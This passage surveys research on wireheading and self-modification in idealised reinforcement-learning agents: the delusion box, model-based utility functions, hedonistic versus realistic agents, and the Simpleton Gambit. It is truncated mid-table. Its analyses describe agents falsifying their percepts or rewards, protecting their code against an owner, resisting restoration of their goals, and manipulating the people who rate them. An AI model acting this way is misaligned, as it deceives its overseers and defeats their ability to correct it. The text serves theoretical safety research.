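The agent that values correct predictions uses the box to make its percepts easy to predict. The argument starts from how many mistakes an agent makes while learning. Suppose there are two possible percepts and the agent always predicts the one with more weight behind it. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the true environment started with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the agent can make at most about 500 mistakes before eliminating everything else.

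The agent needs fewer mistakes to learn that there is a box, because many environments contain one and together they have more weight than the true environment alone. If their combined weight were 2⁻²⁰, about 20 mistakes would lead the agent to favour them over the alternatives. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will use the box as soon as environments with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight. It programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and so avoids the mistakes it would otherwise make while learning the rest of the environment.

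With these figures, the agent makes up to 480 fewer mistakes by using the box. The gain is limited because the environments in the model are deterministic programs, and once an agent has fully learned one, it makes no mistakes even with true percepts. The advantage would last indefinitely in an environment with real randomness. For example, a robot in a room where dirt appears at random would keep making mistakes about its sensor's readings, which it could avoid by using a box that always outputs "clean".

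### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference. It learns most from percepts it did not expect, so it learns little from a box that runs the agent's own program.

Suppose there are 16 hypotheses with equal weight, 8 of which include a delusion box, and one of these 8 is true. If the agent programs the box to output "clean" forever, it can at best eliminate the 8 hypotheses without a box. The other 8 all predict the same output, so the agent can never tell them apart. ρ(h) therefore stays at 8/16 or above, and the agent's utility is at most −0.5. If the agent instead leaves the box alone and studies the inner environment, it may be able to eliminate every hypothesis except the true one, which would lower ρ(h) to 1/16 and raise its utility to about −0.06. Ring and Orseau make the same comparison in general terms. They argue that the environments with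 a box have more total weight than the true environment alone, so an agent that constantly uses the box gets less utility than it could.

Ring and Orseau argue this only for an agent that already knows its environment. Such an agent can still seek knowledge because it uses what it knows only to foresee where its actions lead, and scores the resulting history with its original belief ρ. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly and to approach the same behaviour in the long run. They give no argument for this, though their discussion goes on to state the conclusion for the learning agent. They also claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently, so a learner might well try it, since a trial can settle whether the box exists.

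Hibbard adds the condition that the box must be unable to generate all percepts at random with equal probability. Suppose it could toss a fair coin at every step and output the result. Any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1024, so for an agent whose hypotheses allow for chance, ten steps would reduce ρ(h) by a factor of 1024. The agent's utility would rise towards its maximum of 0 even though it learned nothing about the room, because Ring and Orseau's measure of knowledge depends only on how improbable the percepts are.

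In one *AIXIjs* experiment with simulated agents, the experimenters placed a tile that emitted random percepts next to the starting square. Two agents that sought improbable percepts, one of them with a step-by-step version of Ring and Orseau's utility function, stopped exploring and watched the tile incessantly. A third agent, from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), ignored the tile and explored normally. Its utility is the information it gains about which environment it is in. If it already knows that it is watching a coin, a toss does not change its beliefs about its environment and so gives it no utility. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two kinds of utility coincide when all the environments under consideration are deterministic and differ when some of them are random.

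The difference also showed on grids without a noise tile, where the only randomness came from a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. After 200 steps, the agent that valued information had visited an average of 98.8 per cent of the squares it could reach, while the other two had visited 86.9 and 72.7 per cent. In a variant where the agents knew the whole layout except the dispenser's position, the two noise-seekers found the dispenser and stayed on it, because its irregular rewards were the only unpredictable thing left on the grid. They collected more reward than an agent built to seek reward, a result *AIXIjs* does not explain. The agent that valued information moved at random once it had found the dispenser, because it had nothing left to learn and all its actions were worth zero. An agent in that position has no reason to use or avoid a delusion box.

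### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Up to this point, the agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing can happen to them. In the second half of the paper, the inner environment stores the agent's code and can read and change it. An outside computer of unlimited speed, which the environment cannot affect, runs whatever code is stored there. Each action now has a third part, the code that the agent proposes for its own next step, and each percept includes the code that the environment actually returns.

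For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent. Its utility is 1 at every step when its code is identical to the original code c₀, and 0 otherwise:

u = 1 if cₜ = c₀, and u = 0 if not

Survival in this sense means only that the code stays the same. Such an agent can become very cautious. For example, an environment might offer two actions, one harmless and one that deletes the agent's code for a single step. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never tries the second action again. If that action later becomes safe, the agent will not find out.

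The main result of this half is that the best possible reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent. The argument needs two special conditions:

- The only code that can replace the agent's own is that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0.
- The percept has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, so the agent can falsify its reward without losing any information.

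As long as its code is intact, the reward-seeking agent programs the box to output a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces that code, the reward is 0. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 if the code is the original and 0 otherwise. Both agents also look the same number of steps ahead, so the same behaviour is best for both.

Suppose a cleaning robot plans 100 steps ahead. Cleaning honestly earns it 80. Using the box earns it 100 if nobody interferes, but only 50 if the owner replaces the robot's code with the simpleton's after 50 steps. If the owner does this only to robots that leave the room dirty, the best plan is to set the box to 1 and keep cleaning, which earns the full 100. The robot then cleans only to keep the owner away from its code, and locking the owner out would work just as well. Hutter had suggested that a robot might not hack its reward system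 because this would probably kill it. In Ring and Orseau's model, the box itself is safe to use, so the prospect of destruction gives the agent a reason to protect its use of the box rather than to avoid using it.

The reward-seeking agent and the survival agent behave alike largely because of the first of the two conditions. If the replacement code also set the box to 1 and then did nothing else, the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing by being replaced, whereas the survival agent would lose everything. The reward-seeking agent protects its own code only where the stream of falsified rewards depends on it. The same distinction applies to the offer described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a very high reward in return for giving up all further choice.

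Ring and Orseau believe their special case has a more general meaning and that real reward-seeking agents with access to a box could, "under reasonable circumstances", behave like survival agents. They also think it is reasonable to assume that a learning agent will come to do the same. The equivalence, however, covers only an agent that already knows its environment, including how the box works and what threatens its code.

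Ring and Orseau show no such equivalence for the goal-seeking agent, which must replace its percepts to use the box but may need true percepts to notice danger. They think it will either pursue its goal honestly or first look for a safe situation in which it can use the box for long enough, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent faces a similar conflict, because observing the world helps it to stay intact but risks a wrong prediction. With a simpleton that passes on all percepts unchanged, Ring and Orseau argue that the fully informed version will behave much like a survival agent, because losing its code would expose it to a complex world that it predicts badly. Their conclusion that all three agents become "mere survival agents" is therefore better supported for the reward-seeking agent than for the other two.

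The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, since it can't investigate anything once the simpleton has taken over. To show that this agent does more than try to survive, Ring and Orseau use a simpler relative that gets a utility of 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction. The simpler agent has to stay intact to be surprised, but it gets no utility where its predictions are always right, so it has to keep exploring even when it is safe.

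For this reason they suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. They argue that it behaves as its designers intended, but this assumes the designers intended only that it acquire knowledge. A knowledge-seeking robot would leave the delusion box alone, but would have no particular reason to clean the room. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function is too specialised for most purposes, and that the agent is still prone to the harmful side effects of pursuing any aim, such as trying to control people who get in its way. He suggests instead that an agent could use −ρ(h) as its utility function while it learns about its environment, and then switch to one defined on the model it has learned.

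## Does a utility function over the world remove the incentive?

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard responds to the delusion box by defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its percepts. The agent first infers from its history what kind of world it is in, then assigns a utility to the state of that world.

### From history to model to utility

As in AIXI, the hypotheses about the world are programs, but Hibbard restricts them so that the agent can finish its calculations. The programs use a fixed amount of memory, run every loop a preset number of times and can generate random numbers. From these the agent picks the single program that best explains its history h, with a preference for short ones:

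λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

Here |q| is the program's length in bits, and P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the percepts in h in response to the agent's actions. If q outputs "clean" with probability 0.8 and "dirty" with probability 0.2 at each step, regardless of what the agent does, the percepts "clean", "dirty", "clean" have a probability of 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.128. A program three bits longer is chosen over q only if it gives the history more than eight times the probability that q does.

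A program has internal variables as it runs, for instance one that stands for the dirt on the floor. Let z be the values that these variables take over time. The agent cannot observe z, but the program and the history together determine how probable each z is. The designer supplies a utility function u_q on the history and the internal values, and the agent averages over what it doesn't know:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

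If u_q is 1 when the floor variable is "clean" and 0 otherwise, the cleaning robot's utility is the probability that the floor is clean, given everything the robot has done and perceived.

### An agent that has to guess a hidden variable

Hibbard tests the idea on two small artificial worlds. One of them contains a variable s that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent's action consists of three switches, a, b and c. Switch a is a guess about s, and switch b turns on a delusion box. The agent observes

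o = c if b is on, and o = s if b is off

It gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess at one step equals s at the next step, and 0 otherwise.

The agent does not know at first that s exists, so it spends an initial period learning about its world under a separate training utility function. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off again, o usually returns to its earlier value. Something other than o must have stored that value, so a good model needs a separate variable for it. After the training period, the agent switches to its permanent utility function, which the designer has written in terms of "the environment variable that is observed". In the learned model, that description matches s.

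With the box off, the agent sees each new value of s and guesses correctly for the next three steps. The fourth guess is right half the time, so the average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, the agent never sees s and is right half the time. The table also includes an agent that compares its guess with o instead of s. This agent can set c to its own last guess and match o at every step.

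| Utility compares the guess with | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| the observation o | 0.875 | 1 |
| the model's variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard concludes that the agent in the lower row will not delude itself. Strictly, the calculation only rules out leaving the box on all the time, because the agent needs just one accurate observation in every four steps, right after s has changed. It could run the box during the other three steps without gaining or losing anything. In his book, Hibbard also acknowledges that such agents may experiment with the box to find out how it works.

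### Why a falsified percept earns nothing

The result does not depend on the details of this world. Suppose an agent looks one step ahead and uses the same model to predict its next percept and to work out what that percept would imply about the state s. The expected utility of an action is then

Σₑ ρ(e | ha) · Σₛ P(s | hae) · u(s) = Σₛ P(s | ha) · u(s)

The right-hand side no longer contains the percept e. Before the agent looks, the average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards equals its current belief, so it cannot expect to raise its utility just by arranging what it will see. This is why a robot that covers its sensor still believes the floor is dirty.

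*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* starts from the right-hand side. For a single action, it compares the value that a reinforcement learner maximises with the value that a "utility agent" maximises:

reinforcement learner: V(a) = Σₛ,ᵣ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

utility agent: V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) · u(s)

B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is its probability of receiving reward r in that state. The utility agent's formula contains no r, so changing only the reward does not change the value that agent assigns to an action. Suppose a chess game scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an agent that plays properly wins 60 per cent of its games and loses the rest. Playing properly is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to both the reinforcement learner and the utility agent. Fixing the reward sensor at 1 and losing the game is worth 1 to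 the reinforcement learner and −1 to the utility agent.

This shows that the agent gains nothing from false percepts. Whether it also has a reason to keep its percepts accurate depends on the task. Hibbard argues that it has such a reason, because it must estimate the state of the world as precisely as possible to maximise its utility. In his other example, the agent must match a variable it never observes directly. If it assigns probability P to the variable being true, its best guess has an expected utility equal to the larger of P and 1 − P, and only accurate observations move P away from ½.

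But better estimates help only if they change what the agent does. Suppose dirt falls at random into one of two corners, and the robot can clean one corner per step. If cleaning always works, an accurate sensor raises its success rate from 0.5 to 1. If the dirt always falls into the same corner, the robot does just as well with its sensor covered. Hibbard acknowledges a similar exception: once an agent has an accurate model of a deterministic environment, it no longer needs observations, and its utility function places no extra value on them. In such a world, even a trivial benefit of the cover, such as keeping dust off the lens, would lead the robot to leave it on.

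### Utility functions that reward delusion

Defining utility on the state of the world is not a sufficient safeguard, because that state includes the agent's sensors. An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* constructs a utility agent that wants to delude itself:

u(s) = dₛ(u′(s))

Here u′ is a sensible score for the chessboard, and dₛ is again any distortion of the signal. The utility is a function of the state, as the definition of a utility agent requires, but it is highest in any state where the sensor always reports 1. The agent so defined behaves like a reinforcement learner even though its value formula contains no reward.

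A reader of Beren Millidge's *AGI will have learnt utility functions* (2023) argued that if an agent's utility function broke down and came to depend on sensor inputs instead of the things they track, the agent could still pursue it stably and coherently, as AIXI does. Designers therefore couldn't rely on erratic behaviour as a warning sign.

The appendix closes this gap by splitting the state into an inner state, such as the position on the board, and the delusion dₛ. If utility depends only on the inner state, the delusion no longer appears in the value formula, and the agent has no incentive to falsify anything. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his own utility functions were different in spirit from these, but Everitt and Hutter think a similar argument applies to both.

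The result also holds approximately. If the delusion can change utility by at most ε, the value of every action stays within ε of what it would be without the delusion's influence. Tampering can then beat honest work only if honest work is better for the inner state by no more than 2ε. For the cleaning robot, cleaning is worth 0.8 and covering the sensor is worth 0. If ε = 0.05, the robot still cleans, because the difference of 0.8 is greater than 2ε = 0.1.

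A designer can get a small ε by dividing the description of the world into many short overlapping stretches, scoring each by the same rule and adding up the scores. The sensors take up few of the stretches, so falsifying them changes the total score little. This requires that the description be laid out roughly like the world itself and that the designer care about all parts of the world about equally. The method might suit a designer who wants happy people everywhere on a planet, but not one who wants a particular room cleaned.

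### Finding the room in a learned model

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function applies to. In Hibbard's small worlds, a description such as "the environment variable that is observed" is enough. He warns that such a description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things, and calls it a prior assumption about the environment. For a realistic case, he suggests a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and his health in its model. He expects designers to be able to write such descriptions for agents in the physical world, where they can make valid assumptions.

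*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* argues, less optimistically, that a utility function over the world is hard to specify. Designers may be unable to read how a neural network represents the world, and goals such as making people happy are vague. A reinforcement learner doesn't have this problem, because a person can reward a good result without knowing how the agent represents it. One response is to let the agent learn the utility function too, but then it may have a reason to tamper with the evidence it learns from.

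The same difficulty arose when contributors to the forum LessWrong tried to replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function. Heinisch had defined utility on the history of actions and percepts. Alex Mennen (2012), in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, objected that the agent would exploit any trick that such a function failed to penalise. Mennen's alternative uses the fact that AIXI's hypotheses are deterministic programs. A program q and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in the world, including what the agent never sees, so utility can depend on those two. The value of a fixed plan a₁…aₘ is then proportional to

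Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, a₁…aₘ)

where the sum runs over the programs that agree with the history so far, and ℓ(q) is the length of q.

Suppose two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12, which gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The robot can press a button, and both programs predict that its sensor will then read "clean". In the shorter program the button starts a vacuum cleaner, while in the longer one it turns on a delusion box. The robot can also sweep. This cleans the floor in both programs but stirs up dust, so the sensor reads "dirty". With utility on percepts, pressing the button is worth 1 and sweeping is worth 0. With Mennen's utility, pressing the button is worth 0.8 and sweeping is worth 1.

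Heinisch replied in the comments that this solves wireheading only if the designer can specify which programs contain delusion boxes. In the example, U has to return 0 for the 12-bit program when the robot presses the button, but that program is a string of code with no labels for the floor or the box. Mennen thought AIXI could deal with this easily, because it considers both the program in which the good event happens and the program that merely imitates it. AIXI can work out how probable each program is, but the utility function still has to distinguish the one with the clean floor from the other. Mennen and Heinisch agreed that averaging Mennen's utility function over the programs that fit each history turns it into a utility function on histories. Mennen's version therefore makes no new preferences possible, but it lets the designer define utility by what happens in the world instead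 of what the agent perceives.

Another problem is that AIXI keeps or discards a program based only on whether it predicts the percepts. If the real world is too complex to be among the hypotheses, the remaining programs are approximations that have predicted the percepts well. They may still be wrong about the floor, and the utility function is never applied to the real floor.

### A general theory of utility for AIXI

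Mennen, and later Wyeth and Hutter, required utility to be continuous so that a best policy exists. An agent with a discontinuous utility function could pick a policy that comes within a tiny amount of the best achievable value and stick to it forever. Wyeth and Hutter regard their theory as covering the earlier proposals by Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau. The theory gives such agents a rigorous mathematical basis, but it does not distinguish safe utility functions from unsafe ones. The discounted sum of rewards is also continuous, so the theory covers the original AIXI, which would use the delusion box.

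Designers of such agents have to decide how to interpret probabilities for the possible next percepts that add up to less than 1. This can happen because some of AIXI's programs stop producing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can weed them all out. Designers can treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but then they have to assign a utility to histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation of the history, and the agent assumes the worst one.

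For ordinary rewards with a minimum of 0, the two interpretations give the same values, since the worst continuation brings no further reward. They differ in the perilous environment, where a reward of 2 comes with an even chance that the interaction ends first. Treating that chance as death made the risk worth only ⅔, against 1 for playing safe. If it is ignorance instead, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, since the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The value W of always taking the risk then satisfies

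W = ½ · (½ · 2 + ½ · W) + ½ · 1

which gives W = 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. Anyone who relies on the danger of destruction to keep an agent from interfering with its score therefore has to specify how bad it is for a history to end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they don't consider pessimism the only reasonable response to ignorance either.

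### Percepts, memory and the stored model

A reader of Heinisch's first post on the subject asked how a machine could tell real utility from apparent utility if it has only sensory data. Hibbard answers that people also know the world only through their senses, yet they judge outcomes by their model of it. A model can include the possibility that a sensor is covered, and the agent's record of its own actions is evidence about whether it is. This is why Hibbard insists that the calculation of utility must include actions.

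The record doesn't help if somebody else covers the sensor while the robot is recharging. The robot may then conclude that the floor is clean and stop working. This is an error, but the robot had no incentive to cause it, and a utility function over the world was only supposed to remove that incentive.

Another reader of the same post argued that the exact form of the equations makes no difference. Every machine has to compute some measure and choose its behaviour by it, so it will change the measure itself once it can and learns that doing so is advantageous. This conflates two ways of planning. An agent can predict what number its machinery will produce later and try to make that number large, or it can predict the state of the world and score that state with its current utility function. The second kind of agent gains nothing from a large number in its memory, unless its utility function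 happens to value that. Hibbard also argues, under further assumptions, that such an agent would not rewrite its utility function.

The two sides also explain human behaviour differently. In his 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife. Heinisch's reader held that people are safe only because the skull protects the reward circuitry and most of them have never experienced direct stimulation. Both explanations fit a person who avoids drugs, so the introspection that Hibbard's design draws on is not much evidence that the design works.

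Hibbard's design requires an accurate model. He argues that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. But some errors are more likely to matter than others, because an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted utility will tend to find plans whose utility its model overestimates. These include any way of falsifying its percepts that the model wrongly classes as real success.

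A robot with an accurate model has no reason to write "the floor is clean" into its own memory, because it predicts that the floor will still be dirty. But Hibbard's equations leave the agent's physical implementation out of the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI likewise assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Hibbard suggests including the agent's implementation in its model, but grants that the agent may still make mistakes or fail to stop others from corrupting it.

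### When people's values are the measure

Hibbard later took up this suggestion in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), which describes an agent that learns a model of its own value calculations. An agent with limited computing power can't calculate what it would do with more, so it can't plan its own improvement by looking ahead in the usual way. The self-modelling agent instead records, for each past step, the discounted utility that followed. It treats these records as additional observations, learns to predict them, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. Hibbard compares this agent to DeepMind's Atari player. He doesn't discuss the risk that, because the agent predicts the numbers its machinery produces, it could learn to recreate a fault that once inflated those records.

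Hibbard worries about a different kind of interference, which he calls corrupting the reward generator. He wants utility to come from human values. The agent uses its model of the world to simulate people, has them rate a possible history, and combines their ratings. An agent that maximises these ratings could improve the world, but it could also make people easier to please, or create new people who are.

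The designer has to decide whose values count. If the agent always uses the values people hold just before each action, it keeps up with changes in humanity, but it gains from making people less demanding before its next actions. The designer could instead take all the ratings in a calculation from people at a single date, and move that date forward as time passes. The agent then sees no connection between its actions and changes in the raters. But it chooses its actions as if the date were fixed, so it may prefer to remove the part of its program that moves the date.

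Hibbard chooses the values people hold just before each action and adds a penalty. For an action at step i, the agent compares how people rate what followed by their values before the action and by their values at a later step n:

δ(n) = rating by values at step n − rating by values before the action

Both ratings concern the same events, so a cleaner floor does not raise δ by itself. Only a change in people's standards does. If δ fails a test, the agent records a value of 0 for the action. Hibbard offers three possible tests:

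- δ is never above 0.
- The average of δ over the later steps is not above 0.
- The trend of δ over the later steps is not upwards.

Suppose people's values before the action give a rating of 0.6, and their values at the next three steps give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The differences are −0.3, 0 and 0.2. The action fails the strictest test because the last difference is positive. It passes the test on the average because the differences add up to −0.1. For the trend, Hibbard weights the differences by 1, 2 and 3, which gives −0.3 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.3, so the action fails. The test on the average would let an agent make people more lenient in the long run if it first lowered their ratings enough.

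None of the tests depends on how people's values changed. A robot that uses good reasons to persuade its owner that a little dust is harmless raises δ just as much as one that wears the owner down. The penalty also applies only to past actions, so it prevents future manipulation only if the agent's model generalises correctly from those cases. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will, and thinks designers may have to settle for an estimate of the probability.

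## Would an agent rewrite its own utility function?

An agent with a utility function over the world gains nothing by falsifying its percepts, but the function is stored in memory that the agent may be able to change. Suppose a chess-playing agent submits its moves as lines of text, such as "Knight F3", and receives a description of the board. A bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 for every history, which would give it a perfect score even if it never won a game.

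Everitt and colleagues show in their 2016 paper on self-modification that whether an agent sends such a command depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future and whether it predicts that its own behaviour will change.

### Actions that change the agent

In the extended model, each action has two parts:

aₜ = (wₜ, πₜ₊₁)

Here wₜ is an ordinary action in the world, such as a chess move, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always selects its present policy leaves itself unchanged. The agent can instead select its next utility function uₜ₊₁ and then follow whatever policy is best by that function. This gives it just as much freedom, because every policy is the best one for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the latest action follows the policy and 0 otherwise.

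The agent can't choose from all possible policies. A policy responds to histories, and histories now contain earlier choices of policy, so the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose from a list of policy names, such as all computer programs.

The model lets the agent make any modification to itself at any step, which exaggerates what a real machine can do. A proof that the agent will not misuse this ability is stronger as a result, because it also covers agents with fewer options. Real self-modification may be clumsy or accidental. A robot could plug itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has also changed its future policy.

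Utility in the model depends only on world actions and percepts, not on modifications. A designer could instead penalise every modification, but some are useful, such as one that lets the agent reach the same decisions faster. It may be hard to allow only the useful ones. The agent's belief also ignores modifications, so the agent does not expect the environment to respond to them.

### Three ways to value a modification

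Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and honest play is worth 0.6 a step, for a discounted total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If the agent sets its utility to 1 forever, it no longer has any reason to play well, and its play is then worth only 0.1 a step by the original function, for a total of 1. Both totals start at the first step after the change.

Everitt and colleagues define three value functions, which assess the change differently:

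- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The change is worth 10 to it.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing the actions. It expects 6 with or without the change.
- A realistic agent also uses its current function, but predicts that the altered policy will choose the actions. The change is worth 1 to it.

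In symbols, with E for the average over the next percept and V(hae, π) for the value of carrying on under policy π, the value of an action is

hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[ uₜ₊₁(hae) + γ · V(hae, π) ]

ignorant: Q(ha) = E[ uₜ(hae) + γ · V(hae, π) ]

realistic: Q(ha) = E[ uₜ(hae) + γ · V(hae, πₜ₊₁) ]

The hedonistic V keeps switching to the latest utility function, while the other two keep uₜ throughout.

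| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of setting it to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | rewrite |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | leave alone |

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the original utility function and by what the agent will actually do. By this measure, any of the three agents would score 1 after the rewrite.

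### Why the hedonistic agent rewrites itself

According to the theorem about hedonistic agents, no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that sets utility to 1 at every step. The proof uses only the upper limit on utility. No step can be worth more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The rewriting policy reaches that limit whatever it does in the world. The theorem still holds if the agent can predict its own altered behaviour, because the altered policy also scores 10 by the altered function.

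What the agent does afterwards is less clear. Under a constant utility function all moves are equally good, so it might do nothing in particular and let people switch it off. But if it expects somebody to restore the old function, which would reduce its total from 10 to 6, it has a reason to stop them. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that cares only about surviving in its deluded state to a computer virus, which is very simple but hard to stop. They don't determine which conditions lead to which outcome, and their model includes only changes the agent makes to itself.

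Hedonistic agents have been associated with reinforcement learning, but not every reinforcement learner is hedonistic. If a learner's utility is always "the last reward", it gains nothing by replacing that function with a constant, because its rewards stay the same and it still judges the future by them. A learner is hedonistic only if its utility function is the program that computes the reward and it plans to maximize whatever number that program will later produce.

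### Why the ignorant agent may damage itself

According to the theorem about ignorant agents, two policies have the same ignorant value if they make the same moves and differ only in one modification at one step. The modification doesn't change the value because it affects neither the predicted percepts nor the utility of a history, and the agent assumes that its current policy will choose all later moves.

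The agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a harmful modification. A Mars rover that ignores what a collision would do to its computer can end up driving past a dangerous rock just because that route is slightly shorter. Designers who assume that actions can't affect the agent itself, as in AIXI, typically build ignorant agents. A better world model doesn't necessarily fix the problem, since an agent could model self-modification and still rank its actions by the ignorant value function.

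### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

The last theorem concerns an agent whose initial policy is optimal under the realistic value function. The agent may modify itself many times, but each action it takes will be as good, by its original utility function, as the one it would have taken under its initial policy.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor policy that would make a mistake after some percept e. Under the agent's belief, every percept has a probability above zero, so the possible mistake lowers the expected value of choosing that successor. The agent could avoid this loss by taking the same action now and keeping its original policy. Choosing the flawed successor is therefore not optimal, so the agent does not choose it. The next policy thus acts optimally too, and the same argument applies to its choice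 of successor.

Even a very unlikely mistake is enough for a perfect maximiser to reject a successor. Suppose the successor plays perfectly unless the opponent makes one particular reply, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, in which case its remaining total falls from 6 to 1. Choosing this successor lowers the expected value by 0.9 · 0.001 · 5 = 0.0045.

The theorem permits modifications that don't reduce performance, such as faster code. A successor may also contain bad responses to histories the agent will never reach. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because their value function is defined as expected performance. The theorem shows that this good performance also persists through a whole chain of successors, each chosen by the one before.

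### Goal preservation and Hibbard's earlier result

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also work towards it. Realistic agents do this, but hedonistic agents do not, even though they maximise their value function perfectly. Intelligence alone therefore does not produce goal preservation. The agent must also foresee how a modification will change its behaviour and judge the result by its current utility function.

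Hibbard had already proved a version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent chooses an action and its next policy together, and it changes its policy only if the change is a strict improvement. Hibbard asks why an agent should bother to modify itself for no gain, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same rule. Under this rule the agent never changes its policy. A strictly better policy would have to do better after at least one percept, but the current policy already picks the best combination of action and next policy after every percept.

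This shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Other policies that the agent's value function rates equally highly might do so, and an agent without Hibbard's rule might follow one of them. Everitt and colleagues' result covers every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent breaks ties. The difference matters because Hibbard's statement is also true of an ignorant agent, which has an optimal policy that never modifies itself but also has optimal policies that wreck its computer.

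Hibbard also assumes a constant discount factor. Suppose instead that an agent always counts the next ten steps and ignores everything after them. At step 1, it would want its later self to use up all its resources by step 10. But at step 10, that later self would be planning through step 19 and would save some of them. A realistic agent with such a moving horizon therefore has a reason to rewrite how it will plan, even if its utility function is exactly what its designer intended.

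The result covers the utility function and the discount factor but not the belief. If the agent looked ahead to find out whether another belief would predict better, it would have to rely on the belief it already has. According to Hibbard, it has to look back at its record of actions and observations instead, which ordinary learning already does.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment about whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. The gambit offers an agent maximal utility if it turns itself into a simpleton, which takes the same default action forever.

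If the offer is a real stream of rewards, a reward maximiser should accept, because a reward of 1 at every step totals 10, compared with 6 for honest play. A realistic reward maximiser should also accept, because its current utility function counts rewards and the simpleton will receive them. The theorem about realistic agents does not apply, because it assumes that percepts do not depend on modifications. In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment can read the agent's code, so it can reward the agent for changing that code. Similarly, an agent that faces blackmail might gain by rewriting itself so that it visibly cannot give in.

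LessWrong adds that the offer may be false. Suppose that the default action earns only 0.1 a step, a total of 1, if no payment arrives. If the agent gives the offer a probability p of being genuine, accepting is worth

10 · p + 1 · (1 − p)

which exceeds 6 once p is above 5/9, or about 0.56. A mistaken agent could not correct its error afterwards, because it would have given up its ability to choose.

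Heinisch considered a version in which the gambit replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives the maximum to every possible future. Nothing else in the world changes. Whether the agent should accept then depends on which utility function it uses to score the offer. Heinisch pictured the function as a goal on a screen that may show something different at each step, and compared three agents:

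- Agent 1 uses the function now on the screen and acts as if it will stay there.
- Agent 2 scores every step with the function that will be on the screen at that step.
- Agent 3 judges the whole history by the function on the screen at the end.

In a simpler case, the agent knows that it will become a simpleton at the next step whatever it does. Agent 1 carries on as before. Agent 2 tries to get as much utility as it can from the one step it has left. Agent 3 has no preference among its actions because its final utility function gives all outcomes the same value. Its action therefore depends on how its program breaks ties.

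If the agents can refuse the gambit, Agent 3 always accepts it, and Agent 1 is indifferent unless its utility function happens to refer to the memory where that function is stored. Agent 2 compares the utility it would lose now with the utility it would gain later. Suppose that accepting means losing 0.6 utility in this step and raises utility from 0.6 to 1 in each of n later steps. Agent 2 accepts if 0.4 · n is more than 0.6, so two later steps are enough. Heinisch compared this to people who choose bliss over their future power to achieve things, particularly when they have little to achieve.

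Heinisch faulted Agent 1 for planning around opportunities that it predictably won't take, and Agent 3 for wireheading whenever possible. Heinisch then invited readers to find flaws in Agent 2, the remaining agent. One reader replied that Agent 2 will wirehead too if it has any influence over its future utility functions, because it will steer towards functions that are easy to satisfy.

A small game from the same discussion shows what Agent 1 gets wrong. The agent chooses A or B twice. Between choices, a program predictably alters the payoffs in the agent's memory.

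| Choices | Original payoff | Altered payoff |
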